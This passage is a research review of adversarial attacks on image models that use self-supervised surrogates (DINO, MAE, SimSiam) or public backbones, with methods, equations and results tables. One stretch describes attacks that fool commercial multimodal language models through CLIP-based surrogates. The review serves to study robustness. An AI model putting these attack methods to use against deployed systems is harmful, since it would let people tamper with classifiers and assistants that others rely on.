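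Plain SimSiam was a worse surrogate than ordinary classifiers, whereas these figures would favour contrastive networks if an even balance made a good surrogate. SimCLR is a different method from SimSiam, but results for methods closer to SimSiam point the same way. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports a generally higher shape bias for MoCo v2 and BYOL than for a network trained with labels, and SimSiam is essentially BYOL with one component removed. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) finds a strong texture bias in most self-supervised networks, though SimCLR is again an exception and is less biased.

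The two changes may have opposite effects. Hermann and colleagues found that adding colour distortion to ordinary training raised shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8%, and adding blur raised it to 25.2%. Removing colour distortion should therefore make SimSiam rely more on texture, while a filter that removes fine detail should make it rely more on shape. Together, they could produce a good balance or could equally change almost nothing.

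A more plausible version of the explanation is that attacks transfer better when the surrogate resembles the victim models. The victims here are convolutional classifiers trained with labels, which usually rely heavily on texture. Attacks made on a contrastive network that relies less on texture may disturb features that matter less to the victims. This would explain why plain SimSiam did worse than the surrogate classifier, but not why CDTA did better, since the classifier presumably resembles the victims more closely.

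Shape bias also only indirectly indicates what a feature attack disturbs, because it describes a network's decisions. Hermann and colleagues could still decode an image's shape with 66.2% accuracy, and its texture with 80.9%, from the last convolutional layers of a texture-biased ResNet-50. An attack on those layers can damage shape information even if the network makes little use of it in its decisions.

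*Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (2022) gives no sign that contrastive networks depend unusually strongly on fine detail, which the filter removes in training. It compares the accuracy of linear classifiers on normal images and on images without high frequencies. The ResNet-50 trained with labels lost 6 points, from 74% to 68%, and six unsupervised networks, including SimSiam, lost between 3 and 9. Three adversarially trained versions of MoCo v2 lost only 1 or 2 points, so the filter might push a surrogate towards features like those of a slightly robust model.

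There is also only weak evidence that plain SimSiam failed because it lost colour information, although this seems a simpler explanation, since flowers, birds, food and comics all differ in colour. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked versions of BYOL trained with different image alterations. When each image had its own perturbation, accuracy fell by 60% in the version trained without colour distortion and by 56% in the standard one. Training without colour distortion may make a network slightly easier to disturb, but a version trained with only colour changes and cropping also lost 60%, so the difference may have little to do with colour. These networks were also the targets of the attacks rather than the surrogates, and a network that is easy to fool is not necessarily a good surrogate.

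### Other contrastive networks

SimSiam is one of many contrastive methods, and another might make a better surrogate without any changes. The fairest test would train SimCLR, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam networks with the same architecture and alterations, then run one attack through each against unrelated victims. The architecture has to be the same because it strongly affects transfer. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured how well attacks transfer between 69 ImageNet classifiers and found that the basic type of architecture mattered more than any of the other 12 design features they examined. All three surrogates in the CDTA ablation are ResNet-50 networks, but the ablation covers only one contrastive method.

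Larger comparisons of contrastive networks mostly study questions other than transfer to an unrelated victim. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) covers fourteen self-supervised networks, but each victim is a classifier built on the attacker's own network. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) includes SimCLR and SwAV, but its victim also uses a known public backbone. Success against a victim that shares the surrogate's weights is weak evidence of transfer to an unrelated model.

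Çağatan and colleagues compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 networks with one trained with labels, again as victims. Averaged over several attacks, MoCo v3 kept 40.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the labelled network 34.5% and SimCLR 32.1%. The networks also differed in their accuracy on clean images. MoCo v3 lost 46% of that accuracy under attack, SimCLR 53% and the labelled network 55%. The training methods produce networks with different weaknesses, even when the architecture and training images are the same.

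Researchers disagree on whether contrastive networks are easier or harder to fool. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) reports larger losses under attack for SimCLR, MoCo v3 and SwAV than for a network trained with labels, and better results for BYOL and DINO, which don't push different images apart. But MoCo v3, which does push them apart, was the most robust network in the 2025 comparison. Neither study included SimSiam, which doesn't push images apart, so they do little to explain why it performs poorly as a surrogate.

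The training recipe seems to matter for small contrastive surrogates too. PGA's staged training also beat standard contrastive training, though by much less than CDTA's two changes did.

Recent work has partly moved away from convolutional surrogates. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses vision transformers instead, arguing that self-supervised learning still lags behind training with labels in convolutional networks.

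## Pretrained self-supervised vision transformers as surrogates

Wu and colleagues downloaded two public transformers, DINO and MAE, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 such networks, with between 21 million and more than a billion parameters. Some learned from far more images than an ordinary attacker could train on.

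Downloading a pretrained model lets the attacker skip pretraining, the step that takes the most compute. But the attacker has to accept someone else's training recipe, and CDTA's results suggest that the recipe can matter a great deal. The victim may also contain the same network, which makes the attack much easier, but the victims below have their own weights.

### Patches, queries and keys

The vision transformers that Wu and colleagues used split an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. All the tokens then pass through a stack of layers.

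In each layer, a step called attention lets every token take in information from the others. The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query with every token's key, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values.

Suppose the patch showing a dog's left ear has the query $(1,0)$, the patch showing its right ear has the key $(2,0)$, and a patch of lawn has the key $(0,2)$. The dot products are 2 and 0. With only these two keys and no scaling, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so most of the new information in the left-ear patch comes from the right-ear patch. An attacker can disturb the queries, the keys, the values or the tokens that the layer outputs.

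### DINO and MAE

DINO trains a student network, without labels, to match the outputs of a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks receive altered views of the same photograph. Wu and colleagues classify DINO as contrastive learning. MAE (masked autoencoder) uses masked image modelling with most of the patches hidden.

Contrastive and masked training favour different features. Recognising two crops of the same dog requires some information about its overall shape, while filling in a missing piece of fur requires information about local texture. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that found this difference, and reason that a perturbation that damages both kinds of feature should fool more victim models.

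### How dSVA trains its generator

Their attack, dSVA, trains a generator on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, without using the labels. Let $F_m(x)$ be the features of image $x$ in model $m$, which is either DINO or MAE, and let $x'$ be the generator's altered image. The loss for each model is

$$L_m=\cos\big(S_m\odot F_m(x),\;S_m\odot F_m(x')\big)$$

where $S_m$ contains one weight per patch and $\odot$ multiplies each patch's features by its weight. Training minimises the joint loss

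$$L=\lambda L_{\text{DINO}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{MAE}}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.5, so both models count equally.

Each patch's weight is the attention from the class token to that patch in the clean image, averaged over the layer's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step). In self-supervised transformers, this attention tends to fall on foreground objects. Wu and colleagues also multiply all the weights by 100, but this common factor cancels out in the cosine similarity.

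To see what the weights do, suppose a picture has one dog patch and one lawn patch, both with features $(1,0)$, and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Changing the dog's features to $(0,1)$ lowers the weighted cosine from 1 to 0.01, while the same change to the lawn lowers it only to 0.99. Without weights, either change would lower it to 0.5, so training would not push the generator to concentrate on the dog.

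Weighting the patches works only if a single cosine similarity is computed over all of them together, because the weights would cancel if each patch had its own cosine. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) describes a feature attack that compares each patch separately. In a photo of a dog on a lawn, this would give each patch of lawn as much influence as each patch of the dog.

Training the generator against one model took up to 4 hours on a single RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, and training it against both took up to 7 hours. An individual attacker could do this if they had the pretrained models and a large image collection.

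### Choosing the layer and the features

Wu and colleagues tested different layers, features and values of $\lambda$. With both models, transfer tended to improve with depth and then drop at the last layer, so they attack the second-to-last layer. Earlier feature attacks on VGG networks, by contrast, worked best on middle layers.

Keys worked best for DINO and queries for MAE. The output tokens, the closest equivalent of the features disturbed in attacks on convolutional networks, always did worse, especially with MAE. The reasons are unclear. Wu and colleagues suggest that keys work best for DINO because the student provides the query and the teacher the key, so the key carries the better training signal. This seems to confuse two meanings of "query" and "key", because each network computes its own queries and keys from the view it receives. The advantage of keys with DINO was also smaller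 than that of queries with MAE.

Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 worked best, but values down to 0.3 gave similar results, so the balance between the models doesn't need precise tuning. The other settings may be harder for an attacker to get right, because Wu and colleagues compared them by their success on the victim models, as the CDTA study did.

### Results on twelve classifiers

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 10 out of 255. The twelve victim models were six convolutional networks, five transformers (some with convolutional parts), and MLP-Mixer, which processes patches without convolution or attention. The table gives average fooling rates, calculated from the results for individual victims. ATT is an attack designed for transformers that perturbs one image at a time. ViT is an ordinary vision transformer trained with labels.

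| Attack | Surrogate | Labels in surrogate training | Convolutional (%) | Transformers (%) | MLP-Mixer (%) | All twelve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSVA | DINO | No | 78.8 | 45.9 | 78.8 | 65.1 |
| dSVA | MAE | No | 83.4 | 48.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | No | 91.7 | 63.6 | 85.4 | 79.5 |
| CDA | ViT | Yes | 84.7 | 63.6 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
| BIA | ViT | Yes | 34.5 | 13.2 | 40.7 | 26.1 |
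| ATT | ViT | Yes | 51.7 | 53.0 | 82.5 | 54.8 |
| CDA | DenseNet-169 | Yes | 85.9 | 41.0 | 52.0 | 64.3 |
| BIA | DenseNet-169 | Yes | 83.9 | 22.9 | 39.0 | 54.8 |

The joint version of dSVA has the highest overall average, but it leads CDA on the ViT by only about four points. The two attacks are level on the transformer victims, so nearly all of this lead comes from the convolutional ones. CDA does better on two transformers, Swin-B (62.1% against 59.8%) and PiT-B (59.7% against 50.5%). ATT also scores slightly higher than dSVA on PiT-B, at 51.1%.

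Attacks through convolutional surrogates work best against convolutional victims. BIA with a ResNet-152 surrogate fools ResNet-50 on 92.5% of images, compared with 81.7% for the joint version of dSVA. Attacks through convolutional surrogates are much weaker against the transformers. dSVA works well on most types of victim, but its success rate on the transformers ranges from 41.3% on MaxViT to 85.2% on LeViT.

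DINO, MAE, the generator and the victim models were all trained on ImageNet. The test therefore shows how well the attack transfers between architectures, but is weak evidence of what an attacker could do without the victim's training data.

### Labels, the attack loss and the second model

The largest difference in the table is between two attacks that train a generator against the same labelled ViT. CDA attacks the ViT's class scores and averages 75.6%, while BIA attacks its features and averages 26.1%. This does not show that feature attacks are always weak on a labelled transformer, because BIA was made for the middle layers of convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues found that late layers and separate queries or keys work better on transformers. BIA also averages more than 50% with each of the three convolutional surrogates they tried.

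The difference between DINO's 65.1% and BIA's 26.1% can't all be credited to training without labels, because dSVA also adds attention weights and uses a different kind of feature, and possibly a different layer. Wu and colleagues ran a better comparison by using dSVA on the labelled ViT. DINO and MAE were both better surrogates than the labelled ViT on every victim. This is fairly good evidence that self-supervised transformers suit this attack, although the chosen layer was the best one for DINO and MAE and may not suit the labelled ViT.

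The advantage disappears if the attacker can use class scores. CDA on the labelled ViT beats dSVA with DINO alone on 11 of the 12 victims and dSVA with MAE alone on 10. Training without labels seems to give better features to attack, but it leaves the attacker without class scores, and attacking those worked better when there was only one surrogate.

Using both models adds 13 to 14 points to the average and improves the result on every victim. Shape and texture features may well complement each other, as Wu and colleagues argue, but a generator that has to fool two different networks is also less likely to rely on the peculiarities of one, however they were trained. They don't report an attack on two labelled transformers, or on DINO and a second contrastive model, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from combining shape with texture and how much from having a second surrogate. The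 comparison with CDA has the same problem, because CDA uses only one surrogate.

### Defended victims

Wu and colleagues also attacked six classifiers whose training included adversarial images, again with a budget of 10. The joint version of dSVA fooled them on 73.3% of images on average, compared with 63.1% using DINO alone and 46.3% using MAE alone. The strongest competitor, CDA on the ViT trained with labels, reached 61.1%, about 12 points below the joint version. The paper reports an average margin of 32.98 points for dSVA, which is roughly its lead over the average competitor.

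Newer defences were much harder to beat. Against eight models that use them, DINO alone averaged 19.1%, the joint version 18.2% and MAE alone 13.8%, even with a budget of 16. BIA with DenseNet-169 reached 14.6%, slightly better than MAE alone.

DINO and MAE perform almost equally well against ordinary victims, but DINO is clearly better against defended ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because shape features matter more to robust models. The explanation fits the results, but they did not measure how much the victims rely on shape. Adding MAE to DINO does not always help, and an attacker who expects a strong defence might do slightly better with DINO alone.

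### Other image collections

Wu and colleagues also tested their ImageNet-trained generators across domains, following the BIA study's tests on fine-grained and coarse classifiers. On the nine fine-grained classifiers, which cover birds, cars and aircraft, the best joint version of dSVA averaged 70.2% and BIA with DenseNet-169 averaged 68.0%. BIA did better on the ResNet-50 classifier in all three collections, while dSVA usually did better on the other architectures.

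On the four coarse ones, the best joint version averaged 25.9%, while BIA with VGG-19 averaged 30.9%, helped by victim models with a similar architecture. The paper claims an average gain of about 6% for dSVA across domains, but these averages suggest a small lead on fine-grained classes and none on coarse ones. The cross-domain comparison also omits CDA on the ViT trained with labels, which had been the strongest competitor on ImageNet.

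The attention weights helped both MAE and DINO in the ImageNet tests, but had mixed effects on the fine-grained classifiers. There, they raised MAE's average from 39.7% to 51.8%, lowered DINO's from 57.4% to 51.8%, and barely changed the joint version's. When the models sampled the image every 8 pixels instead of every 16, the weights lowered DINO's average from 61.9% to 39.3%. The best setting therefore seems to depend on the victim and on how finely the surrogate samples the image.

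These tests also provide little support for the explanation based on shape and texture. Wu and colleagues point out that DINO alone beats the joint version on house numbers, one of the coarse collections, where shape should matter most. With steps of 16 pixels and no attention weights, the success rate is 12.9% for DINO alone and 8.9% for the joint version. With steps of 8 pixels, the joint version does better, at 8.8% compared with 6.5%.

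### Do larger or newer models transfer better?

Wu and colleagues chose the original DINO over its successor DINOv2 because DINOv2 learned from a much larger image collection, which would have made the comparison with ImageNet surrogates unfair. They suggest that DINOv2 might transfer better. Pulfer and colleagues compared pretrained models including four sizes of DINOv2, as well as DINO, MAE and several related models.

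Their attack perturbs one image at a time to lower the cosine similarity between its clean and perturbed features. Before computing the cosine, they subtract the average feature vector of a sample of images, because a large component common to all images can otherwise hide the change. For example, the vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting a common $(10,0)$, the cosine is $-1$.

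Attacks on each model rarely transferred to classifiers and segmentation models built on the others, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern. Transfer was more likely between different sizes of the same kind of model, but still inconsistent. These results give no evidence that larger models make better surrogates.

The perturbations in this test were very small, though. Pulfer and colleagues set the average distortion at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale. An attack that changes every pixel value by 10 distorts the image almost four times as much. In a smaller test, they raised the typical change to about 6.4, a ratio of 32 decibels, and tried better attack procedures. The surrogate was iBOT, which combines DINO's training with masked patches. The next table gives the accuracy of classifiers built on three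 other self-supervised models. MSN also trains a student to match a teacher, but it hides some patches from the student.

| Attack through iBOT | MSN (%) | MAE (%) | DINOv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| PGD | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| Momentum | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| SIA | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |

SIA applies different random transformations to different parts of the image before computing the gradient. With the same surrogate and distortion, it reduces DINOv2's accuracy by 51 points, compared with 5 for PGD. The weak transfer in the larger test may therefore come mostly from the small perturbations and the basic attack procedure. Repeating that test with SIA would show much more clearly which models make good surrogates. The smaller test also suggests that DINOv2 is harder to fool than the other two, but this doesn't show whether it makes a good surrogate.

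*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3, as a surrogate. The attack, MPCAttack, targets language models that accept images, and it succeeds if the model's description of the image changes enough. It combines the features of three surrogates: DINOv2, the caption-trained model CLIP, and InternVL3, a small language model with image input. Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 made only a marginal difference, but the other two surrogates may have masked a larger one, so DINOv3 could still be better or worse on its own.

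Replacing the 1-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 with a 2-billion-parameter version improved the attack. But InternVL3 learns from text as well as images, so this is weak evidence about label-free models, and whether size helps them remains an open question. Even a comparison of DINOv2 models of different sizes would be hard to interpret, because the developers trained the smaller versions to imitate the largest one.

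### CLIP learns from captions

DINO, MAE and DINOv2 learn from images alone. CLIP, which is often listed with DINO and MAE as a pretrained vision model, also learned from the captions that came with its 400 million training images, so it is not label-free.

Training on captions doesn't guarantee a good surrogate either. *MF-CLIP* reports that attacks through unmodified CLIP transfer worse than attacks through an ImageNet classifier when both use a ResNet-50. It attributes this to CLIP's features, which separate broad categories well but place similar classes close together. On a dataset of 37 pet breeds, for example, the features form clear groups for cats and dogs but hardly separate the breeds within each group.

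The proposed remedy is to fine-tune CLIP with class labels, using a loss that pushes the classes apart, and then train a generator against the fine-tuned model. By default, the fine-tuning uses the images under attack. This gives the attacker labels and a surrogate adapted to those images, neither of which a label-free attacker would have.

With a budget of 16, the full method lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by an average of 53.6 points across seven image datasets. The next best method, AGS, whose surrogate learns without labels, lowered it by 41.7 points.

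*MF-CLIP* attributes its lead to the fine-tuning, but a further test suggests that the generator contributed more. Switching four per-image attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 to the fine-tuned CLIP raised each attack's average effect on the same victim by only about 6 points, and the best reached 28.1. The generator attack on the same fine-tuned model was more than 25 points stronger. As in the dSVA experiments, how the attacker uses the surrogate matters at least as much as how the surrogate learned.

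CLIP is much more useful against language models that accept images. Li, Xu and colleagues found that removing any of MPCAttack's three surrogates weakened the attack, and that removing CLIP weakened it most. They attribute this to the similarity between CLIP's features and those of the victims' image encoders. With all three surrogates and a budget of 16, untargeted attacks succeeded on 90.6% of ImageNet photographs, averaged over four commercial models including GPT-5. FOA-Attack, which relies on caption-trained surrogates, reached 82.6%. DINOv2 contributes to MPCAttack, since removing it weakened the attack, but its share of the 8-point difference is unknown.

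More recent work still relies on caption-trained surrogates for these victims. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three versions of CLIP and no label-free model. Its targeted attack succeeded in an average of 77.1% of attempts against ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, compared with 36.2% for an older attack through the same surrogates. The new attack improves on the older one by using several of CLIP's later layers instead of only the last, and by favouring perturbations that work consistently across all three surrogates.

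## Victims built on a public self-supervised backbone

Many people who need an image classifier start from a public backbone, a pretrained feature extractor such as SimCLR or DINOv2. They add a small task head and train the head, or the whole network, on their own images. An attacker can download the same backbone and use it as the surrogate, so the victim contains the surrogate or a modified copy of it. dSVA also used public models, but its victims had their own weights.

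This case lies between white-box and black-box. The attacker doesn't know the head, the classes or the owner's training images, so they can't compute the victim's loss. But they know most of the victim's weights, exactly if the owner froze the backbone and approximately if the owner fine-tuned it. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) treats the setting as a special case of cross-domain transfer, because the owner's data and task may be unrelated to those of pretraining. The attacker also has to know or guess which backbone the owner chose, and most of the studies below assume the attacker knows.

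### Why the missing head matters little

Suppose the owner froze the backbone and trained a linear head. Let $\tilde z$ be an image's features minus the average features of many images. The head computes one score per class,

$$s=W\tilde z+b$$

where $b$ contains the scores of an average image. An attacker who knows neither $W$ nor $b$ can still try to reverse the features, turning $\tilde z$ into $-c\,\tilde z$ for some positive $c$. The scores then become $-c\,W\tilde z+b$.

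With three classes, $W\tilde z=(3,\,1,\,-4)$ and $b=0$, the head picks the first class. After a reversal with $c=0.5$, the scores are $(-1.5,\,-0.5,\,2)$ and it picks the third. The class with the highest entry in $W\tilde z$ always ends up with the lowest after a reversal, so the prediction changes unless $b$ strongly favours the original class.

When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the smallest DINOv2 model, the cosine similarity between the class tokens of the clean and altered images fell from 1 to −0.8, and the accuracy of a linear head fell from 96.3% to under 8%.

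### Universal perturbations came first

The earliest attacks on pretrained backbones used universal perturbations, which are single patterns that the attacker computes once, in advance, and adds to every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports that after one network had five more passes of training that included perturbed images, new universal perturbations still fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. Repeating the procedure brought no further improvement.

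Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations*, computed universal perturbations on pretrained models and used them against fine-tuned versions, without knowing the new task. Their method, L4A, attacks the lowest layers. These detect simple features such as edges, which most tasks need, so fine-tuning changes them least. In essence, L4A solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|h_k(x_i+\delta)\big\|_F\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

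where $\delta$ is the shared pattern, $h_k$ gives the features at a low layer $k$, and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared features. Dispersion reduction makes features more alike, whereas L4A makes them larger, which should give the later layers inputs unlike those they saw in training. Neither attack needs a random start.

One variant of L4A attacks the two lowest layers together. Another adds random noise images with brightness and contrast close to those of data the victim might handle. Ban and Dong tested L4A on ten downstream tasks and report that it succeeded far more often than earlier attacks.

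*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which trains a generator to produce a universal perturbation or a patch that covers part of the image. Earlier generators of universal perturbations needed a classifier's output labels, but a pretrained encoder outputs only features. AdvEncoder's generator learns from a separate set of images, so the attack needs neither the pretraining images nor the victim's. The paper reports successful attacks even against four defences adapted to pretrained encoders.

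*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) gives two reasons why existing defences do poorly for models built on a pretrained encoder: the model owner's images differ from those used in pretraining, and changing the encoder's weights easily damages it. Most attacks on such models only try to cause any wrong answer. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) reports no known earlier attack that steered the victim's output towards that of a chosen target.

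### The backbone attack

The simplest attack in this setting perturbs one image at a time. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* calls its version the backbone attack. It is essentially self-supervised perturbation run through the public backbone $B$, with a cosine distance as the quantity to maximise:

$$1-\cos\big(B(x),B(x')\big)$$

The study compares this attack with one that uses a proxy model. To build the proxy, the attacker adds a head to the public backbone and trains it on a labelled task. The attack then targets the proxy's class scores. The proxy can match the victim in training dataset, head depth (one layer or three), and tuning mode (training only the head or all the weights).

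| Attack | Backbone weights | Victim's dataset, head depth and tuning mode | Access to the finished victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Full |
| Proxy model | Known | All, some or none known | None |
| Backbone attack | Known | Unknown | None |
| Query-based (Square) | Unknown | Unknown | Ten queries per image |

The researchers trained 352 models from 21 families of self-supervised backbones. They used each model in turn as the victim and the others built on its backbone as proxies. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures of everyday objects, and one collection each of pet and flower pictures. With four datasets, two depths and two modes, each backbone has 16 versions and therefore 240 pairs of victim and proxy. The total is just over 5,000 pairs, so the reported figure of about 20,000 comparisons probably counts each pair under several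 attacks.

A mismatch in tuning mode hurt the proxy attacks most, followed by a mismatch in dataset, while head depth hardly mattered. The backbone attack beat the query-based attack and almost all the proxy attacks, and came close to the white-box attack. This is plausibly because a proxy's class scores depend on only some of the backbone's features, and the victim's head may use others.

The win over the query-based attack means little, though, because the study allowed that attack only ten queries per image. The study calls the attack strong, but also notes that such methods need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries.

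The success rates are also hard to interpret because they count images that the victim misclassified before the attack. Averaged over proxies, success against models built on backbones trained to colourise grey images was 88–90% on CIFAR-10 and 98–99% on CIFAR-100. A victim that guessed at random would produce success rates of 90% and 99% without any attack. The study gives no clean accuracy for these victims, so they may never have learned the task. For SimCLR with a ResNet-50, a more useful backbone, the averages were 51.6% and 65.9%.

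Another experiment compared the backbone attack with attacks from proxies that matched the victim in everything except the batch size used in tuning. The backbone attack did as well or better on average. But the proxies came from the same SwAV backbone, so both attackers had its weights. The experiment therefore shows only that an attacker who already has the backbone gains little from knowing how the owner tuned it. It does not establish the study's conclusion that knowing the backbone's weights is as useful as knowing everything else about the victim.

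### One perturbation, several tasks

Pulfer and colleagues tested whether damaged features harm several tasks at once. They used the same cosine attack as in their comparison of pretrained models, again changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. They compared this attack, which they call task-agnostic, with attacks on the loss of a single head. The table gives the results for the smallest DINOv2 model, with a frozen backbone and separate heads for classification and segmentation.

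| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation, mean Jaccard index × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Disturbing the patch tokens does nearly as much damage to each task as attacking that task's own head. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks affect other tasks much less. Their conclusion holds for the attack on the segmentation head, which leaves 40.6% classification accuracy, but the attack on the classification head harms segmentation about as much as the class-token attack does.

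The same approach disrupted image retrieval. On the easy version of a test where models find other photographs of the same Oxford building, the smallest DINOv2 model's score fell from 82.1 to 0.6 out of 100. The largest model's score fell from 85.2 to 7.4, so it was only slightly more robust.

Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the image encoder of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, without using its much larger language model. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 76.9% to 41.6%, and a standard caption score fell from 131.4 to 16.4. CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet-style photographs by class name fell from 55.95% to 0.03%. Both encoders learned from captions, so they are not label-free, but the results show how widely the attack applies. The attack also worked on Segment Anything, a general segmentation model.

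The best layer to attack is different when the victim shares the surrogate's backbone. With the DINOv2 model, attacking the class token at the last of twelve layers cut the victim's accuracy to under 8%, while attacking it at the sixth left accuracy at 91.1%. Against unrelated victims, middle layers had worked best for VGG surrogates and the second-to-last layer for dSVA. How specialised the last layer is doesn't matter when the victim's head takes that same layer's output as input.

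Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations don't withstand changes such as resizing or flipping. An owner who resizes incoming images may therefore weaken the attack by accident.

### Are self-supervised backbones unusually fragile?

An attacker with exact gradients can fool almost any undefended network, so these results don't show that training without labels makes a backbone fragile. The ResNet-50 comparison by Çağatan and colleagues, in which the networks themselves are the victims, is better evidence on this question. The table shows what percentage of its clean accuracy each network lost, first averaged over many attacks and then under FGSM alone.

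| Network | ImageNet, all attacks | ImageNet, FGSM | CIFAR-10 with frozen backbone, FGSM | CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 46 | 43 | 65 | 26 |
| BYOL | 48 | 47 | 67 | 31 |
| VICReg | 48 | 41 | 64 | 29 |
| Barlow Twins | 49 | 40 | 64 | 31 |
| SimCLR | 53 | 65 | 58 | 31 |
| DINO | 55 | 67 | 71 | 20 |
| SwAV | 57 | 67 | 79 | 17 |
| Trained with labels | 55 | 49 | 53 | 35 |

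Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised networks are consistently more robust on ImageNet. Their averages support this for five of the seven self-supervised networks, but DINO is level with the supervised network and SwAV is worse. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, the supervised network is the most robust with a frozen backbone and the least robust after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, it is again the most robust with a frozen backbone but comes third after fine-tuning. The ranking therefore depends on the attack, the data and whether the backbone is frozen or fine-tuned.

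The FGSM budget was also tiny, apparently 0.25 on the 0–255 scale. The order could easily change at budgets of 10 or 16, which are common in transfer attacks.

The difference is clearer with universal perturbations, which reduced the ImageNet accuracy of the labelled network and SwAV by 50%, but that of MoCo v3 by only 38%. Architecture also matters. On average over all attacks, DINO lost 42% with a "base"-size vision transformer and 55% with ResNet-50, whereas MoCo v3 lost more with the transformer (51%) than with ResNet-50 (46%).

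The head also contributes to the weakness. Çağatan and colleagues measured how much FGSM changed the direction of the class scores relative to that of the features. On CIFAR-10 with frozen backbones, this ratio was 3.1 for SwAV, which lost 79% of its accuracy, and 1.5 for SimCLR, which lost 58%. Networks with higher ratios tended to lose more, although eight networks are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, the same change in features could harm one owner's classifier much more than another's, and the attacker could not tell in advance which.

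### How far fine-tuning weakens the attack

Fine-tuning the backbone moves the victim's weights away from those of the attacker's copy. Pulfer and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning three backbones on ImageNet, using both full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and adds small trainable corrections to some of them. In their experiments, the LoRA correction to a 768-by-768 weight matrix has 12,288 trainable parameters, about 2% of the number of weights in the matrix.

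They computed each perturbation on the original public model. The table shows the victims' accuracy on ten ImageNet classes.

| Backbone | Frozen, clean images (%) | Frozen, attacked (%) | LoRA, attacked (%) | Full fine-tuning, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.5 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 71.5 | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 85.8 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA offers little protection, while full fine-tuning removes most of the attack's effect. The paper doesn't give the fully fine-tuned models' accuracy on clean images, so the size of the remaining effect is unknown. Attacking the original model's class scores instead of its features worked somewhat better on two of the fully fine-tuned models, reducing accuracy to 77.1% for MAE and 75.7% for MSN.

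*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* partly agrees. Its proxy attacks were nearly as successful as white-box attacks when the owner had trained only the head, but much weaker when the owner had trained the whole model. However, the paper describes its backbone attack as highly effective in both cases, which seems to conflict with the table above.

Several differences could explain this. ImageNet has over a million training images and CIFAR only 50,000, so fine-tuning on ImageNet may move the weights further. The perturbations of Pulfer and colleagues were small, and the backbone study doesn't state its budget. The study's success rates also include the victims' ordinary mistakes. Running both attacks on the same fine-tuned models, at several budgets, would show how much each difference matters.

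The choice of layer may also matter. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the last layer, which fine-tuning is likely to change a lot, whereas L4A attacks the lowest layers. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the patch tokens at the third layer of the frozen DINOv2 model, accuracy still fell to 18.7%. An attack at that layer might survive full fine-tuning better, but they didn't test this.

Çağatan and colleagues found indirect support for Ban and Dong's approach. They compared how much accuracy each network lost on ImageNet with how much it lost on new datasets after fine-tuning. The networks stayed in nearly the same order for universal perturbations, with a rank correlation of 0.88, compared with only 0.12 for per-image attacks. Fine-tuning therefore seems to preserve a network's general weakness to universal perturbations. But they computed the attacks on the fine-tuned networks, so this doesn't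 show that a perturbation made on the public backbone would still work against those networks.

### Why this is weak evidence about unrelated victims

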